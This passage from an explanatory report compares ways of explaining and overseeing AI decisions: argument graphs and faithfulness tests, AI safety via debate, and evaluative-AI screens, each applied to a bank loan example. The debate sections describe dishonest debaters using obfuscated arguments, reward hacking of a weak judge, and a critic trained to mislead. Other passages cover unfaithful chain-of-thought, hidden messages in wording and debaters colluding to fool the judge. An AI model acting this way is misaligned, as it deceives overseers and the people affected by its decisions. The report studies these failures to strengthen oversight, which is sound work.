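Freedman and colleagues' results give an idea of how much this can matter, because they ran ArgLLMs both with a neutral starting score for the claim and with the model's own rating of it. These are the accuracies on medical exam claims with one argument on each side:

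| Model | Rating of the claim, no arguments | Arguments from a neutral start | Arguments plus the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o also rated the claim, accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.83, or about 45 more correct claims out of 500. Both settings include the arguments, so the improvement came from the rating, a single number that nothing in the graph explains. The rating alone scored 0.82, so adding the arguments gained about five correct claims.

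GPT-4o's results are typical. Rating the claim beat the neutral start in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and test. The full system's accuracy was always within four percentage points of the accuracy of the rating alone, and it was lower about as often as it was tied. This suggests that much of the system's accuracy comes from a judgment the model makes before the arguments have any effect, though it would take a claim-by-claim comparison to show whether the two gave the same answers to the same claims.

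In the loan example, if the model first rates "the bank should approve the loan" at 0.7, the same two arguments lower the score to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the system recommends approving. Any starting score above 0.625 leads to the same recommendation. An officer who asked why the system recommended approval would find that the arguments favour refusing the loan.

Tied scores may explain part of the gap. Models tend to give round numbers, so both arguments may often get the same score. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, it then stays there and counts as false. Starting from a rating of the claim instead breaks the tie, but then an unexplained number decides the case.

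The 0.74 from a neutral start is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, so the arguments and their scores contain real information. But the arguments don't account for all of the 0.74 either. A model that already treats a claim as true may score the supporting argument higher for that reason, and its unexplained judgment would then affect the result through the arguments' scores instead of the starting score.

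Dejl and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their newer experiment on brain-tumour treatments. Starting each treatment at 0.5, rather than at the model's overall rating, matched the oncologist-reviewed labels better in all 12 matched comparisons, by up to 32 percentage points. They suggest that ArgEval, which rates treatments before it receives the patient's details, gave high scores to treatments that were wrong for particular patients. Their lenient match rate also favours scores near 0.5. When they measured the ranking of treatments instead, the adapted ArgLLMs did better with the model's rating in three of four comparisons. A bank therefore can't assume that using the rating will help or that it will hurt.

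If the rating does improve accuracy, the bank has to choose between that accuracy and a recommendation that its arguments fully account for. If it keeps the rating, it could show it on a separate line, such as "the model's overall impression: 0.7", so that the officer at least knows that part of the recommendation has no stated reason.

### A checking procedure

Davies and Bearman describe three ways for a chain of thought to be unfaithful. The model may reach an answer first and write reasons for it afterwards. It may need to write in order to compute its answer, even though the words do not reflect that computation. It may also hide information in its choice of words. No single test detects all three. An argument graph also needs several tests, and five are practical for a bank. The examples again use the loan with a neutral start, where approving comes out at 0.40.

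A sensible first test is *regenerating*, which means running the same application through the whole system perhaps 20 times. If some runs recommend approving and others refusing, chance played a part, so the reasons from any one run can't fully explain its recommendation. If the recommendation stays the same while the arguments keep changing, there may be many good reasons for it, or the model may have reached its answer before generating the arguments. The other tests can help distinguish these two explanations.

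Regenerating also shows how much change to expect when nobody has altered anything. Li and colleagues used a similar baseline in their security study. Suppressing the internal activity they were studying changed 15 of 59 verdicts, but suppressing random activity also changed between 5 and 11.

The next test is to *delete an argument* from the graph and recalculate. Without the missed payments, the score for approval rises to 0.80, and without the income it falls to 0.10. So the refusal depends on the missed payments, and disputing them is worth the applicant's time. If deleting an argument doesn't change the score, the recommendation didn't depend on it. Deleting every argument leaves the starting score. If the model set that score at 0.3, the system will still refuse the applicant even with no arguments left.

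This test is exact for a graph but ambiguous for a chain of thought. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model working out the square root of 144 still answered 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have reached the same answer another way. If deleting a step does change the answer, the cause may only be that the edited text is unlike anything the model would write.

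Deleting an argument tests only the formula. To test the model, the bank can *reverse a fact* in the application and run everything again. Suppose it changes two missed payments to none:

- If the missed-payments argument disappears and the strength of approving rises, the model was using the file, and the argument did what it appeared to do.
- If the argument stays, the model is not reading the file properly.
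- If a new objection takes its place, such as a short credit history that the model had never mentioned before, and the system still refuses, the model probably settled on refusing first and then looked for reasons.

The bank should also change facts that ought not to affect the recommendation. Dejl and colleagues included sex in their invented patients' details for this purpose, because it normally has no bearing on which glioblastoma treatment is suitable. The bank could change the applicant's district or, as in the hint tests from the chain-of-thought studies, add a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If adding the note raises the score for missed payments by more than the score varied between identical runs, the note has affected the recommendation without appearing in the graph.

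*Rewording* the application without changing its meaning should barely change the scores. If "missed two payments" gets 0.8 and "was late with two instalments" gets 0.55, the model is responding to the phrasing, which in this case decides the loan. Davies and Bearman recommend rewording chains of thought to test for hidden information. If a model does worse when it has to continue from a paraphrase of its own reasoning, the exact wording carried information that a reader could not see. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a biased score can also stay stable under rewording.

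Finally, the bank can *ask the model directly* whether to approve each loan, in a fresh session and without any arguments, and compare its answers with the graph's verdicts over a few hundred applications. If they almost always agree, the arguments may capture the relevant information the model has learned, or the model may be choosing arguments and scores to fit an answer it already has. Reversing facts helps here too. If correcting the payment record changes the graph's verdict but not the direct answer, the direct answer rests on something the graph leaves out.

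If the bank acts on the graph's verdict, the graph shows how the system calculated its recommendation, even when the model's direct answer differs. If the bank acts on the direct answer and attaches the graph as an explanation, then whenever the two disagree, it gives the applicant reasons for the opposite decision.

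## Having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge

In the systems described so far, a formula weighs the arguments. In *debate*, a judge weighs them instead, reading an exchange between two AI systems that defend opposing answers and deciding which system won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In the loan case, one system could argue for approving the loan and the other for refusing it, with the loan officer as the judge.

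### How a debate works

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both systems receive the question.
2. Each gives its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, so each does whatever makes it likelier to win.

Irving and colleagues let both systems choose the same answer. Many experiments instead assign them opposing answers, so one system has to defend a false answer.

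The loan debate might open with the applicant's income. The system arguing for refusal answers that she missed two payments, and its opponent replies that she missed them because of an illness that is over. The system arguing for refusal must now dispute that explanation or lose. It can't switch to a new objection, such as how recently she started her job, because the rules treat switching arguments as admitting defeat. This rule is based on the assumption that a well-trained debater uses its best argument first.

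An argument graph of the same case would include her job, her savings and any other considerations the model had generated. A debate follows a single line through the possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but a beginner can still learn something about which opening was better from one game between two strong players.

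One advantage of leaving the weighing to a person is that an officer can see that two statements about the applicant's income make the same point, which the DF-QuAD formula can't detect. But the bank can't delete one argument and recalculate the officer's verdict, and the transcript leaves out any reason that neither system raised.

A single line of argument also works badly when a case rests on many weak reasons, because refuting one of them should not decide the debate. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

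### Why lying should be harder than exposing a lie

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An opponent can refute a lie by finding one fact that doesn't fit, so a liar needs a story that fits all of them.

Suppose the applicant is self-employed, and the system arguing for approval overstates her total income for the past 36 months. The officer has no time to add up three years of bank statements. The opponent asks for the total for each half of that period. If the overall total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, and the opponent says which. They then split that half the same way, and after at most six splits they are arguing about a single month, so the officer has to check only that month's statement. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

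"AI Safety via Debate" also proves a theoretical result about which problems a judge can settle. A judge who can only check an answer against the evidence supplied with it can settle the class of problems called NP. With debate, the same judge can settle PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper calls the result an analogy.

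In a small experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest side did not have to name its digit in advance, so it matters that each side commits to a claim early. The debaters also could not lie about a pixel. In a debate about a loan, the bank statements would have to be evidence that neither side could falsify.

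### Errors that neither side can find

The splitting procedure works only if the opponent knows which half is false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with people as both debaters and judges. They solved several problems, including that some debaters used an ambiguous phrase and later picked whichever meaning suited them. They fixed this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know what had been said since.

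They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments that both sides know to be wrong somewhere, although neither can find the error. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number used as a code-breaking challenge. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, which is extremely hard.

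Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to spot this particular trick, but they were able to construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

In the loan case, the opponent may have learned from thousands of files that businesses like the applicant's do not earn this much. It is confident that the total is wrong but can't identify the wrong months. To the officer, this looks much like a dishonest opponent attacking an honest argument, because in both cases nearly every entry the officer checks in a long list is correct, and one system claims that there is an error somewhere.

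Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

### The prover-estimator reply

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that a debater gains little from an error it cannot find itself. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. A person judges what is left after the last round. If the prover got the direction of the estimator's errors right, it earns points in proportion to their size.

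Suppose the prover makes a false claim and hides the error in one of ten subclaims, all of which must hold. The estimator can say that the overall claim is false and still give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, because one false subclaim makes the overall claim false. If the prover doesn't know which subclaim is false, it will probably pick a true one. The estimate for that subclaim is off by only 0.1, so the prover gets little reward. If it hides the error among ten more subclaims in the next round, the estimate will be off by about 0.01.

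This rule makes it harder for honest provers to win, because an estimator can also cast doubt on a true argument. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs an argument that survives small doubts about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if, for every *ε*, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, so a low *ρ* means that small doubts about the subclaims add little doubt about the conclusion.

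For example, suppose the bank requires that the applicant's income covered the repayments in more than half of the past 36 months. If the prover says it did in 24 months, six of those would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so *ρ* is 24/6, or 4. If the prover says 19 months, one error would be enough, so *ρ* is 19.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a simpler protocol. The opponent can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with more important subclaims more likely to be picked, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover is wrong about the applicant meeting the bank's rule, the claims about at least six of the 24 months are false, so a random pick finds a false claim at least a quarter of the time. An officer who checked eight of the 24 at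 random would find at least one false claim about 94% of the time. With the 19-month argument, the officer would have to check all 19.

If each month's claim rests on further subclaims, the chances of finding the error at each level multiply. With two levels and *ρ* = 4, a single pass finds the error at least one time in 16. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better without assumptions about how human judgments work. Their guarantee also holds for every individual question, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that an honest estimator wins on average.

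Neither guarantee has much practical evidence behind it yet. The definition of stability in an early version of the prover-estimator paper caused an error in the main theorem, and a later version corrects this error. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in the first full trial with language models, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Consultancy as the comparison

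Researchers test whether the opponent helps by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for a single answer. The consultant is usually assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. A loan officer reading a recommendation and its defence is one example.

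Much of the early work used stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that the debaters had read the story and could show certified quotes from it, while the judge had not. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy in this setting. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

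Those gains may have come mainly from judges seeing passages of a hidden text. Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind (2024) also tested tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat judges who answered alone. A bank can therefore expect less from debate if its officers already read the whole file.

### People judging COVID-19 claims

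In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, and had them judge whether claims from a set of 121 were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each with three rounds in which the judge could ask questions.

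| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3 before rounding. The improvements reported in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, and the 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

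Consultancy did badly because people followed the consultant when it was wrong. When it argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge ended up wrong about half the time. Across all sessions, judges finished with the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and about 37% when it was wrong.

The comparison also depends heavily on the consultant being wrong half the time. If people responded in the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, those two figures imply that they would reach about 79% accuracy, well above the 70.1% they reached with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time. These estimates are rough, because a real adviser's mistakes would fall on harder questions, where people may be easier to mislead. But a bank whose system is usually right can't assume that debate would make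 its officers more accurate overall. The case for debate is stronger where the bank cares most about its system's mistakes.

### People judging unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants in total, on subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then saw Claude Opus 4.5 argue for one statement or for both, and chose again.

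The numbers of people below are inferred from the reported percentages. They add up to 493, so they may leave out a few participants.

| Experiment | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

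Of these changes, only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It probably overstates the debate's effect, because the group happened to start well below chance, and people who ignored the debate and guessed again would have risen to about 50%. On its own, 57.6% of 92 people is not clearly better than guessing.

The other groups make the finding more believable. Three of them answered the same question before and after a debate, and their combined result rose from about 48% to 59%. That gain is smaller than the headline figure, but it is based on 324 people. Consultancy ended at 48.8%, but only 80 people were in that condition, so the difference from debate could still be due to chance.

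Discussion after the debate did little for accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when people talked with each other and from 54.3% to 57.1% when they talked with the AI models. Combining people's separate verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. For an important loan, a bank might therefore decide more accurately by having several officers vote separately than by having them meet to discuss it.

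### AI models as judges

Human judges are expensive, so many proposals use a weaker AI model instead. Rahman and colleagues got encouraging results with AI judges. With debate, these judges reached 69.8% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges. The AI judges reached 78.5% when the prompt gave them a particular person's background and beliefs.

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI judges, with mixed results:

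| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could not improve their accuracy much.

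The researchers also instructed models to start from a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told the models to answer from the false perspective but to revise it if they saw good reasons, so some of them may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognize the correct answer.

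Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models did improve through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In the paper's version of debate, one model solves a problem and a critic, played by the same model, agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defends its solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than one with a consultant that is wrong half the time, because the model never has to argue for an answer it rejects.

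The researchers used 976 coding problems and 120 logic puzzles. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Judge checked, without and with a critic |
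|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the general ability of the models. It would still make sense for both to matter, since a judge gains nothing from a critic that knows no more than it does, and the judge can't tell whether an objection is good without checking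 it.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference, and on the coding problems, a second solver defending its own solution was not an effective substitute for the critic.

### Using debate to train a model

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training method. The systems would learn by debating each other, and users would need only the answers after training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports progress in training the debaters, and newer work examines whether the answers themselves improve.

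In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged the solutions, and its approval was the reward. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model was learning to win approval for wrong solutions, which is called *reward hacking*. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and training on the true answers.

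The two-point gain is modest. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early runs, it won nearly every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Even then, it raised trivial objections alongside real ones. Telling the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because training rewarded it for winning. Kenton and colleagues describe similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the answers also became more accurate while the critic misled the judge with spurious criticisms.

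In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that sometimes lies, because they discard it after training and keep only the model that gives the answers. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. That reasoning does not apply to a bank that wants to show the criticism to its staff, because an officer would be reading arguments from a system trained to win. The bank should therefore test such a critic on correct recommendations and count its false objections.

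Brown-Cohen and Kenton also note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems are trying to win. Two systems that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

### When to add an opposing system

Before paying for a second AI system to act as a critic, a bank could run a trial on old loan files with planted errors. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting mistakes in the kind of case the system will face. If loan officers working alone find as many of the planted errors as the critic does, the critic only gives them more to read. If the critic finds more, the bank should also check whether officers open the documents it cites. The fair comparison is with the bank's ordinary recommendation, not with a consultant that has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

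One independent critique is probably enough for everyday decisions. A rebuttal may be worth adding when the judge is weak, since it helped when Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge during training. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a less adversarial alternative in which the systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. The paper reports that this improved judge accuracy by an average of 12.9%.

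In either design, the officer has to be able to verify the final point in dispute. If the systems disagree about whether a payment arrived on time, the officer needs that month's bank statement. If they disagree about when the illness began, the officer needs the doctor's letter and a way to confirm its date. To check a claim that missed payments predict default, the officer needs the bank's repayment records and someone who can interpret them. If a claim rests on dozens of entries, the officer should ask how many would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, and check a random sample if the answer is more than a few.

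An officer cannot settle every dispute by looking something up. Whether parental leave should count as a career break, for example, is a question about the bank's policy, and a debate might show only which system argues better. The officer should pass that question to whoever sets the policy. If a document that would settle the dispute is missing, the officer should ask the applicant for it before choosing a winner.

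## Showing a person the reasons for and against

A loan officer who judges a debate has to read the whole exchange. For most loan applications, the bank will want something quicker, such as a single screen that lists the arguments. The screen's designer decides whether it shows a recommendation, which arguments it includes and how many clicks it takes to reach them. In experiments, these choices changed how often people agreed with an AI system that was wrong. The same experiments had mixed results on whether seeing both sides leads to better decisions.

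### Evaluative AI

Evaluative AI shows the evidence and leaves the choice to the person. Miller explains the idea with two hypothetical friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, tells you what counts for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you bring up. In a survey during a talk, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

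What people say they prefer may be a poor guide. Miller cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on designs that force people to think, for example by making them answer before they see the AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance slightly, and participants liked them least.

Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing a mark on the skin. The system highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the mark's colour, its place on the back, the scarring and the occasional bleeding count for that diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, its itchiness and a recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at melanoma in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin-cancer images.

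In the loan case, the officer could look at the arguments about the full loan first, then select a smaller loan and compare.

Miller thinks this approach suits decisions with medium or high stakes that come up rarely and leave time to explore. Recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale, so a bank that handles thousands of applications might use this approach only for borderline and disputed cases. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer.

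### What the screen can show or hide

The designer has three choices to make:

- **Recommendation:** show it or withhold it.
- **Coverage:** give the evidence about one option or about all of them.
- **Access:** put the evidence on the screen at once, or wait until the person asks for it.

Miller's version withholds the recommendation, covers every option and waits for the person to ask. If an experiment compares this version with an ordinary recommendation and finds a difference, we can't tell which of the three features caused it.

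Some designs fall in between. Yin and colleagues propose a ranking that expresses the system's preferences but is not meant as a decision. In their medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at a strength of 0.40 and a bronchodilator gets 0.31, which narrows the choice without settling it. When there are only two options, however, ranking one above the other amounts to recommending it.

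Coverage also means less when there are only two options. Whatever counts for approving a loan counts against refusing it, so a separate list for each option would repeat the same arguments. The important difference is then whether the screen shows the arguments on both sides or only those for the option the system favours.

### An experiment with house prices

Le and colleagues ran the first controlled test of evaluative AI. They recruited 302 people online and showed each person 12 houses, each described by six features. For each house, participants divided 100 points between a low, medium and high price to show how likely they thought each price was. By design, the AI was right about six houses and wrong about the other six, but participants did not know this.

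One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction or any indication of which price range the evidence was about. The last group saw evidence for and against all three price ranges, with no prediction. Bars showed how strongly each feature counted for or against a price range, as calculated with the weight-of-evidence formula.

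| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence about one unnamed option | Evidence about every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Minutes to finish | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Over-reliance here is the share of the AI's wrong predictions that participants agreed with, and under-reliance is the share of its right predictions that they disagreed with. Two groups never saw a prediction, so for them these figures measure agreement with an answer they couldn't see, and some of that agreement must be coincidence.

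The group with evidence about every option had a significantly better Brier score than either of the others, and took no longer. The improvement was small, and on average all three groups did worse than 0.25, the score the paper's formula gives someone who puts 50% on their chosen answer every time. The AI was wrong about half the houses, which probably explains some of the poor scores.

Over-reliance fell much more, but the drop can't be credited to the two-sided evidence. Over-reliance went from 74% to 54% when the researchers only hid the prediction, and to 53% when they also gave evidence about every option. That one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

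Evidence about every option seems to have helped people tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. People who saw a recommendation agreed with it 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong, a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap was 5 points for people given evidence about one unnamed option and 22 points for people given evidence about every option.

That comparison makes evaluative AI look slightly better than it should, because evidence about an unnamed option is hard to use. For example, a loan officer might be told that two missed payments strongly favour one decision, but not which decision. A fairer test would have named the option. The experiment also had no group that saw the recommendation together with evidence about every option, and no group that worked without help.

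### When the evidence points the wrong way

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues gave the same 12 houses to 95 new participants and asked them to explain each answer. On 10 of the 12 houses, participants who saw evidence about every option relied on it more than the other groups did. They also noticed when the evidence did not clearly favour one option, which people who saw a single recommendation had no way to do. For example, one house had similar evidence for a low and a medium price, and a participant wrote that either could be right but that medium was "overall more balanced".

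Another house showed the limits of the method. Every feature counted in favour of a medium price, and the evidence against a high price was strong. All the participants chose medium, but the true price was high.

Showing a person evidence for and against each option doesn't protect them from a factual error, because the same model produces all the evidence. If one of the missed payments in the loan case actually belonged to another customer, an officer who carefully compared the options would see the same false record under each of them.

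### An experiment that found no benefit

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a different result. The 375 participants, all in Germany, each estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. They were given 20 characteristics of each person, including age, education, part-time work and smoking. The AI was a simple statistical model that was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool. Participants received £3, plus up to £6 more for accurate estimates.

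| What participants saw | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI: evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, not far from the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% every time. But the differences between the groups' scores were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.154), so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI made people's scores worse. The three groups that saw evidence took significantly longer than the other two, though they did not report significantly more mental effort.

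In the evaluative AI group, participants had to press one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it. Of the 91 people, 57 opened both lists for all four estimates. Those who clicked usually opened the two lists within seconds of each other. They seem to have treated the buttons as a delay before the full display, whereas Miller had hoped people would use them to test an idea of their own.

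### Why the two experiments disagree

The kind of recommendation probably explains part of the conflict. In Le and colleagues' study, the AI recommended a category, such as "medium", which doesn't show how sure the AI is. Evidence about every option supplied that information. In Kornowicz's study, the AI recommended a probability, which expresses its confidence, and participants also answered in probabilities. Anyone who copied the AI's numbers could expect a score of about 0.178. People who saw only the evidence had to turn a list of characteristics into a percentage themselves.

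The number of options also differed. Le and colleagues' participants chose among three price ranges, each with its own set of evidence. Whether income is above or below the median is a two-way choice, so an ordinary explanation that lists the pros and cons of one option already covers the evidence about both.

Access to the evidence is a more obvious explanation, since the house-price screen showed it from the start and the income screen hid it behind buttons. It can't be the whole explanation, because the group in Kornowicz's study that saw all the evidence at once did not do significantly better than people without AI either. The AI was also wrong about half of the houses but only a quarter of the people, so following a recommendation was less likely to lead to an error in the income task.

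Finally, Kornowicz's study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the house-price study. With only four estimates per person, participants' scores varied by roughly one and a half to two times as much. That variation could have hidden a real difference of 0.023, the improvement over recommendations that Le and colleagues found.

For a bank, the two studies together suggest that showing evidence about every option is most likely to help when there are several options and the system would otherwise show only a category, with no indication of confidence. If the system can already give a reliable probability, there is no good evidence yet that replacing it with arguments improves decisions.

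### Two-sided explanations in fact-checking

The house-price and income tasks used short lists of features, but language models write paragraphs, and a well-written paragraph can be persuasive whether or not it is right.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this. Eighty people judged claims based on Wikipedia, half of which were false. One group read a one-sided explanation of whether the claim was true. Another read two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, wrote the explanations. The table divides the claims by whether the one-sided explanation reached the right answer, which it did 78% of the time.

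| What participants saw | Accuracy when the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

The two-sided explanations helped people avoid many of the model's mistakes, but also led them to reject many of its correct answers. Overall accuracy works out to about 69% from these figures, compared with the 74% that Si and colleagues report for one-sided explanations. People did about as well with the plain passages as with the two-sided explanations on claims the model got wrong, and at least as well on claims it got right. But the passages were slower to use, taking two and a half minutes per claim compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

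*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which persuasive arguments for the AI's prediction made people rely on it more without making them more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

Explanations can work better when the reader can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an explanation against the text. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and people who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5%. People who saw the answer with the AI's probabilities instead got 47.0%, so probabilities cannot always replace reasons. Even with explanations, participants recovered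 from the AI's wrong answers less than half the time.

### Putting the documents on the screen

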